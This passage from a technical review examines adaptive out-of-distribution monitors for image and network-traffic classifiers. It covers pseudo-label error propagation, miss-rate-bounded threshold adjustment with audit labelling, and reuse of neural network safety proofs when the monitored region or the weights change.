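A wrong pseudo-label affects more than one image because the system learns from it. Rios and colleagues call this error propagation. Suppose an image of a dog has an error of 4 for dogs and 5 for foxes. Its score is 0.8, so the detector correctly leaves it with the old classes. But if the detector has already given a few other dogs the pseudo-label "fox", the fox model fits dogs better than it should. The error for foxes might fall to 3, which raises the score to 1.33 and puts this image above the threshold. The detector may then give it the pseudo-label "fox" too, which would distort the model further.

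The damage continues after the batch, because the detector stores the distorted model and the classifier trains on the wrong labels. The threshold can also be set badly, because the validation set includes inputs that the detector labeled as new in earlier rounds, and nobody has checked most of them. With several new classes, the system can also confuse one new class with another, such as a fox with a hedgehog, which cannot happen with only one.

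Labelling in repeated rounds should limit these errors, because the detector starts with the clearest cases. A model fitted to a few obvious foxes makes the next foxes easier to recognise, so the detector can leave doubtful images until its model has improved. When Rios and colleagues made CONCLAD use all its human labels and assign all its pseudo-labels in one pass, detection fell by an average of 11.2 percentage points. However, both incDFM and CONCLAD accumulate pseudo-labels from round to round, and neither has a step for withdrawing them, so an early mistake stays in the training data.

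Rios and colleagues measured the damage from a detector's labeling mistakes in the incDFM experiments. They updated each detector once with the images it had judged to be new and once with the images that really were new. The table shows how often a new image then scored as more novel than an old one.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, own judgements | CIFAR-10, true novelties | CIFAR-100, own judgements | CIFAR-100, true novelties |
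|---|---|---|---|---|
| incDFM | 98.2% | 98.2% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| Same error measure, single pass | 74.0% | 83.0% | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| Classifier's confidence score | 66.6% | 73.8% | 45.7% | 67.2% |

incDFM lost almost nothing by learning from its own judgements, whereas the confidence score lost more than 20 points on CIFAR-100 and ended up worse than guessing. But each batch contained one new class, so these results cover only the easier case.

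For several new classes, Rios and colleagues compared their usual method with a version in which people labelled every image the detector confidently considered new. The extra labels raised the average detection score only from 88.2% to 90.4%, and they conclude that their method keeps error propagation small. However, the difference was much larger on CIFAR-100, where full labelling scored 90.3% and the usual method 81.6%. On the other four image collections, the two versions were within 1.5 points of each other.

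Pseudo-labels can also do harm if the system chooses them badly. In *CUAL*, Rios, Ndiour and colleagues (2024) used the CONCLAD score in training a classifier and compared it with a system that judges confidence by entropy, a measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes. On a collection of 50 ImageNet classes, the entropy system classified 76.1% of images correctly when it learned only from human labels, but 61.7% when it added pseudo-labels. With the CONCLAD score, pseudo-labels raised accuracy from 79.1% to 86.6%. Even with eight times as many human labels, the version without pseudo-labels reached only 83.6%. This result is the strongest support for the Intel group's position, but it depends on a score that picks the right images.

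All these experiments assume that the old classes keep looking the same. If dogs start wearing raincoats, their errors for the dog class rise, and the detector may mistake them for a new class. The Intel researchers leave such changes to future work. CONCLAD therefore addresses only novel classes, one of the three causes of a warning that Kueffner and colleagues distinguish.

The method also needs new images to be fairly common. Rios and colleagues tested incDFM on CIFAR-10 batches in which at least a fifth of the images were new. As the share of new images dropped to a fifth, a score that combines precision with the share of new images found fell only from 98.2% to 95.0%, while the single-pass version fell from 72.1% to 44.2%. In a batch with one fox per thousand dogs, the most unusual dogs could easily outnumber the foxes among the images that receive pseudo-labels.

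### Learning from normal data alone

*CND-IDS* (Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing, 2025) uses even less supervision to detect attacks in network traffic. It trains an intrusion detector without any labelled attacks, because no one can label examples of an attack that has never occurred before. The detector uses the feature reconstruction error from incDFM, but it has only two classes, normal and attack.

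The system starts with a set of clean records, known to contain only normal traffic, and a stream of unlabelled records that may contain attacks. It sorts the stream into clusters with k-means, then gives the pseudo-label "normal" to every cluster that contains at least one clean record and "attack" to the rest. Next, it trains a small network to learn features that separate the two groups, preserve information about the input, and stay close to the features learned earlier. It then fits principal components to the features of the clean records and classifies a new record as an attack if its reconstruction error is high.

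In CONCLAD, a dog mislabelled as a fox becomes part of the fox model. In CND-IDS, by contrast, pseudo-labels affect the known region only indirectly. A wrong one can distort the features, but only clean records define what is normal. The pseudo-labels were still useful, since removing the training goal that uses them lowered the average F1 score from 76.9% to 66.2%. F1 combines the precision of warnings with the share of attacks caught.

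This protection depends on the clean set. The researchers reserve 10% of the normal data for it, which is about 227,000 records in one of their four datasets. Someone has to confirm that all of these records are normal, so the system still needs a great deal of human knowledge even without attack labels. Any attack in the clean set becomes part of the model of normal traffic. A single clean record also gives its whole cluster the pseudo-label "normal", so an attack that closely imitates normal traffic can be labelled normal along with thousands of genuinely normal records. Traffic from a harmless new program may form its own cluster and be labelled an attack.

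CND-IDS scored up to 6.1 times as high as a competing method that learns from unlabelled traffic, but on average only 1.08 times as high as a plain reconstruction-error detector that does not learn from the stream. The experiments set the decision threshold with Best-F, which searches for the threshold with the best F1 score. Computing that score requires labelled attacks, which an operator would not have.

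Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing (2026) removed this dependence in *ACORN-IDS*. They set the threshold two standard deviations above the average error on a reserved set of clean records, which should produce false alarms on about 2.3% of normal traffic. They also allow for changes in normal traffic over time, a case that the Intel group leaves open. To follow these changes, the system needs new clean records at every stage, so it cannot learn a new kind of normal behaviour until someone has confirmed that examples of it are clean.

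When both normal traffic and attacks changed, ACORN-IDS was better on average than its rivals at detecting attacks it had already encountered. For attacks it had not yet encountered, its average F1 score was 57.2%, slightly below the 58.7% of SLAD, a detector that learns only from clean records. On one dataset, ACORN-IDS scored 28.6% and SLAD scored 52.5%. The extra learning from unlabelled traffic did not reliably help detect unfamiliar attacks, which matter most to a novelty detector.

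Fuhrman and colleagues also found that the system must store its old pseudo-labels along with the records. Performance fell severely when the system stored only the records and assigned new pseudo-labels each time. The stored labels help the system retain its earlier decisions, but presumably also its earlier mistakes.

### Other ways to learn without an oracle

Researchers outside these two groups disagree about how far to trust pseudo-labels. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Novel Class Discovery via Feature Enhancement and Adaptation*, consider them too error-prone for long-term learning. Their system trains the classifier to spread its predictions for a whole batch evenly over the new classes. This avoids forcing each image into a single, possibly wrong class, but it requires a batch that contains only new classes, and the number of new classes must be known.

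*Freeze and Cluster* (2025) keeps the pseudo-labels but simplifies the rest of the method. It freezes the network after the first, labelled stage, because further training did not improve the features and sometimes made them worse. It then clusters the new images and estimates the number of new classes from the data. *Proxy-Anchor and EVT-Driven Continual Learning Method for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) handles batches that mix old and new classes, also without labels after the first stage. A novelty detector separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs in each batch, and a second algorithm searches the unfamiliar ones for new classes. The detector's mistakes can therefore still affect the search, as they can in CONCLAD.

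In *Learning After Model Deployment*, Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025) return to asking for a label on every flagged input, but they try to learn more from each answer. Their system also uses a frozen network and represents each class by the average of its activation vectors. A new label only shifts that average. If nine images of a class average 0.40 on some neuron and the tenth is 0.60, the new average is 0.42. The system keeps flagging a new class until it has updated the average a set number of times, so a single label cannot make the class count as known. The labels can come from a human co-worker or another knowledgeable agent. The researchers note that a model trained on both images and text could help supply labels, but they leave this to future work because such a model cannot guarantee that its labels are correct.

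## The case for moving the boundary only within a proven limit on missed inputs

Active monitoring and CONCLAD both expand the set of inputs a monitor accepts without measuring how many foreign inputs it accepts as a result. Vishwakarma and colleagues, and later Yamada and colleagues, consider accepting a foreign input worse than a false alarm, so they let a monitor loosen its boundary only while an upper bound on its miss rate (the share of foreign inputs it accepts) stays within a limit the user chooses, such as 5%.

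A monitor that flags everything satisfies any limit on missed inputs, but people must then examine every input and the classifier saves no work. The monitor should therefore accept as many known inputs as the limit allows. Engineers commonly set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of known inputs, and they tolerate whatever miss rate follows, which is why standard detectors let so many foreign inputs pass. Like the approach described here, *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats misses as worse than false alarms, in its case for medical images, but it uses a small number of labels near the boundary and proves no limit on misses.

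Both methods need only a score for each input, so they work with almost any detector. Several of the scores the researchers tested come from activation vectors. One measures how far a vector lies from the closest training vectors, and another is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. VIM combines the network's outputs with the part of the vector that the main directions of the training data do not capture, which is much like the feature reconstruction error. A high score here means that an input looks familiar, so the distance of Kueffner and colleagues would also work with its sign reversed. The monitor accepts inputs that score above the threshold, so lowering the threshold loosens the monitor.

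### Estimating the miss rate

Vishwakarma and colleagues keep the score fixed and move only the threshold. The threshold starts at its highest value, so the monitor flags every input and a person labels each one as known or foreign. After each input, the system estimates the miss rate (the share of foreign inputs that score above the threshold) for every candidate threshold. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate and adopts the lowest threshold whose total is at most 5%. If no threshold meets this limit, the monitor keeps flagging every input.

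False alarms cannot push the boundary outwards here, however many there are, because the label "known" adds nothing to the estimate. The monitor loosens only when it has enough evidence that foreign inputs score low. In active monitoring, by contrast, a needless warning about a dog in a raincoat can raise the threshold for dogs.

The miss rate becomes harder to estimate once the monitor accepts some inputs, because people no longer see them. Suppose people labelled 400 foreign inputs while the monitor was still flagging everything, and 20 of these scored above a threshold. The estimated miss rate at that threshold is 20/400, or 5%. Ignoring the margin, the monitor adopts the threshold. Another 400 foreign inputs of the same kind arrive, and the monitor flags 380 and accepts 20. If people label only the flagged ones, the labelled data now contain 780 foreign inputs, of which 20 scored above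 the threshold, so the estimate falls to 2.6% although the true rate is still 5%. The system would then loosen the threshold, people would see even fewer of its misses, and the system would loosen it again.

Audit labelling corrects this bias by also asking for the label of each accepted input with a fixed probability *p*, which is 0.2 in the experiments. People then label about 4 of the 20 accepted foreign inputs. Each of these represents itself and four unlabelled ones, so it counts 1/*p* = 5 times. The estimate becomes (20 + 4 × 5) / (780 + 4 × 5), which is 40/800, or 5% again. The audits might by chance catch two of the 20, which would give 3.8%, or seven, which would give 6.7%, so the margin has to cover this variation.

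The two papers use slightly different divisors. Vishwakarma and colleagues divide by the number of foreign inputs that people have identified, counting each once. In the example, this gives 40/784, or 5.1%, which errs slightly on the safe side. Their proof that the estimate is correct on average also counts the foreign inputs that nobody labelled, a number that is unavailable to the system. Yamada and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the weight to both the numerator and the denominator, as in the example above.

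The probability of an audit can vary between inputs. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) describes a related method for controlling errors on a stream, which can audit informative inputs more often provided that the probability of an audit never falls below a set minimum. If an accepted input had no chance of an audit, it could never count towards the estimate, and no weighting of the other inputs could correct for that.

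### The margin

The system recalculates after every input and always takes the loosest threshold that passes. If the estimate for a threshold dips by chance, the system will adopt that threshold. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for one threshold at one moment chosen in advance. Over 100 independent checks, at least one such interval would fail with a probability of 99.4%. Successive checks on a growing record share most of their data, so the risk still rises with repeated checks, but more slowly.

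The margin must therefore hold for all thresholds and at all times at once. Statisticians call a guarantee of this kind anytime-valid. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) defines it for a system that keeps updating as data arrive: with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every version of the system in the whole sequence stays within the tolerated error rate. Vishwakarma and colleagues use the margin

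margin = √( (3*c* / *N*) × [2 ln ln(3*cN* / 2) + ln(2*L* / δ)] )

where *N* is the number of labelled foreign inputs, *L* is the number of candidate thresholds, and δ is the probability of failure that the user tolerates. The first term in the square brackets pays for checking at all times. It grows extremely slowly, from about 4.0 at a thousand foreign inputs to 5.3 at a million. The second term pays for checking many thresholds, by dividing the tolerated probability of failure among them.

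The factor *c* accounts for the audits. It is 1 as long as the monitor flags everything, and afterwards it is 1 + β(1/*p*² − 1), where β is the share of labelled foreign inputs that came from audits. Of 1,000 foreign inputs at a miss rate of 5%, the monitor flags 950 and people audit about 10 of the other 50. This makes β about 1% and *c* about 1.25, so the margin is 12% wider than without the factor. With *p* = 0.05, people would audit only two or three of the 50, but each would count 20 times, so *c* would be about 2 and the margin 43% wider. Rarer audits require fewer labels but make the threshold more cautious, and the audits have to continue for as long as the monitor runs.

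Standard results about such margins assume independent observations. The observations here are not independent, because whether a person labels an input depends on the current threshold, which depends on all earlier labels. The researchers instead show that the estimate's accumulated error is a martingale, a running total whose next step is zero on average, whatever has happened before. A 2015 theorem by Balsubramani limits how far such a total can get from zero at any time, as long as each step has a known maximum size. The maximum here is 1 for a flagged input and 1/*p* for an audited one.

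### How many foreign inputs come before the first acceptance

The monitor cannot accept anything until the margin alone has shrunk to the limit. At that point, a threshold passes only if no labelled foreign input has scored above it. The formula therefore gives a minimum number of foreign inputs that people must label first. For a limit of 5%, δ = 0.2 and *c* = 1, the condition is

*N* ≥ 1,200 × [2 ln ln(1.5*N*) + ln(10*L*)]

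The user sets the number of thresholds, and Vishwakarma and colleagues do not state how many they used. The smallest *N* is about 13,800 with 100 thresholds and about 16,600 with 1,000.

The experiments used a smaller margin of the same general form:

tuned margin = 0.5 × √( (*c* / *N*) × [ln ln(0.75*cN*) + ln(1/δ)] )

The researchers considered the constants in the theoretical formula too pessimistic and chose new ones by simulation. With the same limit and δ, the tuned margin reaches 5% after 332 foreign inputs, compared with a theoretical margin of 31% for 100 thresholds. The table converts these numbers into total inputs, all of which people have to label.

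| Margin | Foreign inputs needed | Total inputs if 20% are foreign | Total inputs if 1% are foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical, 100 thresholds | 13,800 | 69,000 | 1,380,000 |
| Theoretical, 1,000 thresholds | 16,600 | 83,000 | 1,660,000 |
| Tuned | 332 | 1,660 | 33,200 |

For comparison, an operator who fixed a single threshold in advance and tested it once would need only 32 foreign inputs. If all 32 scored below the threshold, the operator could be 80% confident that the miss rate was under 5%. Part of the difference comes from checking all thresholds at all times. The rest comes from using a formula that does not account for rates near zero fluctuating less than rates near one half.

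In the simulations with the tuned margin, the first acceptance came after an average of 1,770 inputs when 20% were foreign and 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both figures correspond to about 354 foreign inputs, slightly more than the 332 from the formula. The constant 0.75 may explain the difference, since the researchers write that they searched values from 1.5 to 4.75 for it, and a value of 3 would give about 355.

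The wait also grows with the inverse square of the limit, so halving the limit makes the wait roughly four times as long.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate stays within the limit at all times after a short initial phase. It also bounds the time the monitor takes to accept its first input and the time it takes to come close to the best possible threshold. The initial phase ends when *cN* reaches 173 ln(8/δ), or 639 foreign inputs for δ = 0.2. With the theoretical margin, the initial phase makes no difference because the monitor is still flagging every input when it ends. With the tuned margin, the monitor can accept its first input after about half that many foreign inputs, before the initial phase ends.

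With the chosen δ of 0.2, the guarantee would hold with 80% probability, so one deployment in five could break the limit at some time without contradicting the theorem. An operator of a medical system would probably want a smaller δ, which adds relatively little to the wait. Under the theoretical margin with 100 thresholds, lowering δ to 0.01 raises the wait from about 13,800 foreign inputs to about 17,500.

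The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent draws from an unchanging mixture of known and foreign data, that very extreme scores are rare, and that every label is correct. The first assumption matters mainly for the foreign inputs, because the miss rate at a given threshold stays the same if the known inputs change or the foreign ones become rarer. Vishwakarma and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the known inputs drifted towards the foreign ones. The monitor then accepted fewer known inputs but stayed within the limit.

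The limit applies to foreign inputs as a whole. If foxes make up 4% of them, the monitor could accept every fox and still satisfy a limit of 5%. The limit also does not cover misclassified inputs from known classes.

### Tests of the first method

Vishwakarma and colleagues first simulated 100,000 scores, 20% of them from foreign inputs. The known scores averaged 5.5 and the foreign ones −6, both with a standard deviation of 4, so the two groups overlapped. At a miss rate of exactly 5%, the best threshold accepts 89.1% of the known inputs. A fixed threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs far exceeded the 5% limit throughout. With the tuned margin, the miss rate stayed below 5%, and the monitor's threshold approached the best one as labels accumulated. The miss rate came within 2.5 percentage points of the limit after 6,500 inputs on average, and within one point after about 40,000, although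 the second figure varied greatly between runs.

In the experiments, the method broke the limit when it ran without any margin, so a margin is necessary in practice. The experiments give less support for requiring the margin to hold at all times at once, because a classical margin that is valid only at a single moment also kept the miss rate below 5%.

The results were similar for real images, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and scores from several detectors. The tuned margin worked in these runs, but the proof does not cover it. With the theoretical margin and 100 thresholds, the monitor would have flagged the first 69,000 of the 100,000 simulated inputs.

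The simulation used to tune the constants also supports a weaker guarantee than the one promised. The researchers simulated 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, estimated its bias after each toss, and counted a failure whenever the true value lay outside the estimate plus or minus the margin. They repeated this 100 times and picked constants that kept the average failure rate below 5%. By their description, they averaged the failures separately for each number of tosses, but a margin can fail in fewer than 5% of runs at every toss and still fail at some point in many more runs. The simulation also estimated only one quantity, whereas the monitor chooses among many thresholds. However, a fair coin's results vary more than those of any biased coin, so a margin that suits a fair coin is wider than necessary for a miss rate near 5%.

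### Retraining the score

With a fixed score, the overlap between known and foreign inputs limits what the monitor can accept. After the monitor has run for a while, however, people have labelled hundreds of foreign inputs. The first method uses these inputs only to set the threshold. ASAT (adaptive scoring and adaptive thresholding), the method of Yamada and colleagues, also uses them to learn a better score.

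The new score comes from a small two-layer network that maps the classifier's activation vector to a single number. ASAT trains this network on stored known images and the foreign inputs labelled so far. The training objective rewards scores above a threshold for known images and penalises them, 1.5 times as heavily, for foreign inputs. The classifier does not change, so the activation vectors stay the same.

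Training produces a threshold along with the score, but does not ensure that the threshold meets the limit on missed inputs. ASAT discards this threshold and finds a new one by the first method, using an estimated miss rate and a margin. In the 2026 version, ASAT then adopts the new score only if it accepts more of the stored known images than the old score does, by more than the statistical error. The 2025 version had the opposite sign in this test, so a slightly worse score could pass.

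ASAT schedules retraining by the number of new foreign inputs. In the main experiments, it retrained after every 100 such inputs at first, then every 500, and finally every 1,000. Frequent retraining adapts the score faster but widens the margin, because the guarantee has to hold for every score the system uses.

Neither method teaches the system a new class. A labelled fox helps ASAT keep flagging foxes as foreign, whereas active monitoring and CONCLAD collect labelled foxes to accept them later. If engineers added foxes to the known classes, the group of foreign inputs would change, and they would have to remove the old fox labels from the estimate.

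### The variant that the theorem covers

Unlike the first method, ASAT retrains the score to push the labelled foreign inputs below the threshold. If it then uses the same inputs to estimate the miss rate, the estimate will tend to be too low because the score was trained on them.

In *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) stated their theorem for the method as they ran it, which estimated the miss rate from all labelled foreign inputs. In the revised paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Yamada and colleagues restrict the theorem to a "calibration-safe" variant, which estimates a new score's miss rate only from foreign inputs that arrived after the score was trained. The old score stays in use with its own threshold until some threshold for the new score passes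 the test, so the monitor always runs on a score with a valid bound.

The revised paper states that its experiments do not use this variant. They include the training inputs in the estimate, use each new score immediately, and replace the theoretical margin with a tuned one. The tuned margin has the same form as before, but Yamada and colleagues raised the leading constant from 0.5 to 0.65 to allow for the changing scores. They leave open why reusing the training inputs works well in practice.

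ASAT's theoretical margin requires far more foreign inputs than the experiments used before replacing a score. Its formula has 2 ln(4*UL*/δ) in place of the last term in the first method's formula, where *U* counts the scores used so far. With 100 thresholds, δ = 0.2 and only the initial score, the margin reaches 5% after about 23,900 foreign inputs. A stream of 100,000 inputs with 20% foreign contains only 20,000, so a monitor that followed the theorem exactly would accept nothing in that stream. A second score would need about 25,600 further foreign inputs before it could replace the first, while the experiments replaced scores after as few as 100.

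### What ASAT gains

In the main experiments, Yamada and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the known data. The foreign images came from either CIFAR-100 alone or a mixture of CIFAR-100, small ImageNet photographs and pictures of places. One input in five was foreign, the audit probability was 0.2 and the limit was 5%. They compared ASAT with the first method and with a fixed threshold, starting from two different scores and repeating each run five times.

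ASAT and the first method both kept the miss rate below 5% in all four settings. ASAT started more slowly because of its wider margin, but later accepted more known images than any threshold on the original score could have within the limit. The gain depended on the quality of that score. When it started from the energy score, which uses only the classifier's final outputs, ASAT increased the share of accepted known images by over 40% towards the end of the run.

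This result depends on choosing the threshold carefully. The researchers also trained an ordinary two-way classifier of the same size on the known images and the labelled foreign ones. It learned to tell them apart but accepted well over 5% of the foreign images, because nothing in its training enforced the limit.

More simulations varied the limit. They used the same two overlapping groups of scores, with 100,000 inputs, 20% of them foreign.

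| Limit on the miss rate | Inputs before first acceptance | Final miss rate | Known inputs accepted at the end | Best possible within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66,004 | 0.2% | 49.6% | 71.1% |
| 5% | 2,534 | 4.2% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| 10% | 672 | 9.0% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| 20% | 209 | 19.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

With a limit on missed inputs of 5% or more, the monitor ended up close to the best possible result. At 1%, it flagged every input for two thirds of the stream, even with the tuned margin, and was still flagging far too many at the end. Someone who wants a very low miss rate therefore needs either a great many foreign inputs or a tighter formula for the margin.

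### When the foreign inputs change

When a robot moves from a kitchen to a workshop, it meets different unfamiliar objects, and the old labels no longer reflect how often the monitor misses them. An estimate based on all past labels would be slow to reflect the change. Both research groups therefore tested a version that uses only the most recent labelled foreign inputs, such as the last 5,000 or 10,000. A short window adapts faster, but the margin can never shrink below its value for that number of inputs. Under the theoretical margin with 100 thresholds, the first method would need a window of at least 13,800 inputs to accept anything, so neither of these windows would be large enough.

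Vishwakarma and colleagues also use the margin to detect a change. If the estimated miss rate minus the margin exceeds the limit, the foreign inputs have probably changed, because chance is unlikely to explain the excess. In a cautious version, the system then empties the window and goes back to flagging everything. The miss rate drops to zero at once, but people have to label every input until the system has enough new evidence.

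When the foreign inputs change, the system can exceed the limit until it reacts. In the ASAT experiments, the foreign images changed after 50,000 inputs. When they changed from digits, house numbers and textures to everyday photographs, which look more like CIFAR-10, the miss rate rose above 5%. The opposite change caused no breach. When the foreign images changed from places to CIFAR-100, ASAT exceeded the limit by more than the first method did, because its score had become specialised in recognising places. It then recovered quickly and again accepted more known images than the first method. These breaches were temporary, but their harm depends on what the monitor accepts in the meantime.

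### When the labels are wrong

Yamada and colleagues assume expert labels and leave labeling errors to future work. Random mistakes would do little damage, because if people overlook one foreign input in ten regardless of its score, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same proportion and the estimate stays about right.

But people are more likely to overlook foreign inputs that look familiar, and these tend to have high scores. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 foreign inputs score above a candidate threshold, a miss rate of 8%. If people mistake half of these 80 for known inputs, the system counts 40 misses among 960 foreign inputs, or 4.2%. With enough data to make the margin small, the system would accept the threshold under a limit of 5%. More labels would shrink the margin further but would not correct the estimate as long as people kept making the same mistake.

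## The case for re-verifying before the boundary moves

A monitor with a limit on its miss rate can still accept a small share of foreign inputs, and the limit holds only with a chosen probability. A safety proof is stricter because it covers every input in a stated set, but it can depend on a monitor to check that the system's inputs stay inside that set. If the monitor later extends its boundary to include an input from outside the set, it will accept inputs that the proof does not cover.

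### The monitor as an assumption in a proof

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues used a monitor in this way for a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and outputs the next point and direction for a car to follow. They wanted to prove, for example, that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right.

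Proving the network safe for all possible images was infeasible because camera networks can have millions of neurons, too many for exact methods. An analysis that allows every combination of pixels also finds counterexamples that no camera would record, such as images without any texture. The researchers therefore analysed only the last few layers, starting from the activation vectors at a layer close to the output. If every vector in a set leads to a safe output, so does every image that produces a vector in that set.

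The proof assumes that neuron values stay within a set built from the training images, much like the set a box monitor uses. For example, if a neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 in training, the set limits that neuron to [−0.1, 0.6]. A new image could break this assumption, so a monitor checks it during operation and raises a warning when a value falls outside its range. The proof covers the output only while the monitor accepts the activation vector.

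Boxes were often too loose for a proof because they include combinations of neuron values that no real image produces. In some cases the researchers also recorded the smallest and largest differences between the values of neighbouring neurons, which excludes some of these combinations. Using images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved the property about the far left. They could not prove the stronger property that the network never suggests steering straight ahead when the road bends to the right, and they suspect the network itself is the main reason.

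The proof also needs a way to recognise right-hand bends. No one can define a right-hand bend as a formula over pixels, so the researchers trained a small extra network to detect them from the activation vector. If a fraction γ of all images show right-hand bends that this network fails to detect, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ.

Suppose the monitor flags a value of 0.65, and a person confirms that the network's output was correct. Raising the neuron's upper limit to 0.65 also admits many vectors that nobody has judged. In the earlier two-neuron example, a single label enlarged the area of class B's box by 75%. The growth is far greater with more neurons. In a 40-neuron layer, raising the threshold in active monitoring from 1 to 1.4 multiplies a box's volume by about 700,000. The network may be safe throughout the added volume, but the old proof does not cover it.

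### Reusing a proof for a larger region

Cheng and Yan assume that the region will grow, and they do not argue against monitors that adapt. Safety guidelines for automated driving, such as UL 4600, recommend watching for abnormal cases in operation, and they expect engineers to respond by enlarging the verified set and fine-tuning the network many times. Because verifying everything again each time could take enormous computation, Cheng and Yan work out when an existing proof carries over to the enlarged set or the fine-tuned network.

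Their main method requires engineers to keep the intermediate results of the first proof. For each layer in turn, the verifier stores a set containing every value the layer can produce from the previous set. The last stored set lies within the safe outputs, so any value that lands in a stored set leads to a safe output, wherever it came from. Engineers therefore only have to check whether the first two layers map the whole enlarged region into the set stored for the second layer. If they do, the old proof covers the rest of the network.

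The paper illustrates this with a small network. It has two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, which originally lie between −1 and 1. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the first two layers compute

*n₁* = ReLU(*x₁* − 2*x₂*)

*n₂* = ReLU(−2*x₁* + *x₂*)

*n₃* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*)

*n₄* = ReLU(2*n₁* + 2*n₂* − *n₃*)

By interval arithmetic, *n₁* and *n₂* are at most 3 and *n₃* is at least 0, so *n₄* is at most 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 − 0 = 12. The verifier stores the interval [0, 12] for *n₄*. The monitor then encounters new data that raises the upper limit of both inputs to 1.1. The same calculation now gives upper bounds of 3.1 for *n₁* and *n₂* and 12.4 for *n₄*. Since 12.4 is outside the stored interval, the old proof seems useless.

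The interval calculation is too pessimistic, however, because it treats the maximums of *n₁* and *n₂* as if they could occur together. *n₁* reaches its maximum of 3.1 only when *x₁* is 1.1 and *x₂* is −1, and *n₂* is then 0. An exact solver accounts for this and finds that *n₄* is at most 6.2, when *x₁* is −1 and *x₂* is 1.1. Since 6.2 is below 12, the network is also safe for the larger region. The upper limit of the inputs could rise to 4 before *n₄* reached 12. Reuse works here because the first proof was imprecise and stored a much larger interval than it needed.

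If the enlarged region does not fit at the second layer, engineers can try later layers. They compute a new, larger set for each layer in turn and check whether the next layer maps all the values in that set into the old stored set. Once a layer does, the old proof covers the remaining layers.

Another method needs only the final stored set and a Lipschitz constant, a number ℓ that limits how quickly the output can change:

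|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ ℓ × |*x* − *y*| for all inputs *x* and *y*

If a new input lies within a distance κ of some old input, its output lies within ℓκ of an old output. In the paper's example, the old region is [1, 2] × [1, 2], and engineers extend it by 0.01 on every side. The new corners are about 0.014 away from the old region, which the researchers round up to κ = 0.02. With ℓ = 100, each new output is within 2 of an old one. The old outputs lay in [1, 8], so the new ones lie in [−1, 10]. This is within the safe range of [−10, 10], so the proof still holds for the extended region.

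This example only just passes the test. If engineers extended the region by 0.02 on every side, κ would be about 0.028 and the upper limit of the outputs would be 10.8. The test would then fail, but the network might still be safe, because all the conditions in the paper are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

Cheng and Yan tried their approach on a one-tenth-scale model vehicle that follows a lane using a camera. They verified only the layers after the convolutional layers that process the image, because verification tools could not handle the whole network. For the first proof, they recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron at the start of the verified part and added a buffer. They then drove the vehicle around a track with a monitor running. Whenever a value fell outside its limits, they recorded the wider limits, and these formed the region for the second proof. In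 four cases, the second proof took 0.16% to 5.27% as long as the first.

### When the weights have changed as well

Fine-tuning a network invalidates the old proof even if the region stays the same, because the network now computes a different function. Cheng and Yan's first remedy is to test each new layer separately. If every new layer still maps the old set before it into the old set after it, the whole chain holds for the new network. The checks are independent, so engineers can run them in parallel. They can also check several layers as one block. In a six-layer network, they might keep only the sets stored after layers two and four, and check three blocks of two layers each. Larger blocks are harder to check but more likely to pass, because the values between layers inside a block no longer have to fit the old sets.

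If a single layer fails, engineers can replace its stored set with a larger one and follow the extra values forward until they fall back into an old set. If the values never do, engineers have to verify the rest of the network by ordinary means. In the worst case, the failure occurs at the first layer and none of the old proof is usable.

Some verifiers prove properties of a simplified network whose outputs include all those of the real one. If the fine-tuned network fits the same simplification, the proof still applies.

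The new proofs for the fine-tuned versions of the vehicle's network took 4.2% to 37.5% of the original time. These figures count only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the total computation was greater. The researchers fixed the convolutional layers during fine-tuning so that the monitored values kept their meaning. Otherwise, they would first have had to rebuild the region from data.

If engineers freeze the network up to the feature layer and add an output for a new class, such as foxes, the stored sets for the frozen layers remain valid and only the final layers need a new proof. If they retrain every layer, as active monitoring may do with its copy of the network, all the stored sets could become invalid.

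### Verifying while the system runs

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, verify the network during operation. At each time step, they verify it only for the inputs that are relevant at that moment. The check has to succeed before any other component uses the network's output. If it finds a violation, the system must stop until someone has repaired the network. Wei and Liu leave methods of repair to future work.

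Verification at every step must be fast, so the verifier reuses results from the step before. It splits the input set into smaller branches because its estimates are more precise on small sets. In one example, the inputs range from −5 to 3 and the outputs must stay in [−2, 12]. For the whole range, the verifier estimates outputs of [0, 13], which exceeds the upper limit and so can't prove safety. For the branches [−5, −1] and [−1, 3], it estimates [2, 10] and [0, 5], which are both safe. If the range then grows to [−6, 3], only the first branch changes, so the verifier rechecks that branch and reuses its result for the second.

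The verifier can also check a larger branch than it currently needs. For example, if it checks [−6, 0] instead of [−5, −1] and finds outputs in [0, 12], that proof still applies when the branch later grows to [−6, −1]. The verifier can prepare for weight changes in a similar way. If it replaces a weight of 2 with the interval from 1.9 to 2.1, the result also covers a network in which training has moved the weight to 2.1.

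Wei and Liu tested these techniques on a network that predicts a person's movements from their recent velocities. The network had four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. In the first test, the permitted range of one input grew slightly at each of 100 steps, much as the known region of an adaptive monitor grows.

| What changed | Time from scratch | Time with reuse | Share of inputs verified from scratch | Share verified with reuse |
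|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input range | 11.2 s | 0.95 s | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| All weights | 11.6 s | 0.43 s | 93.7% | 93.1% |
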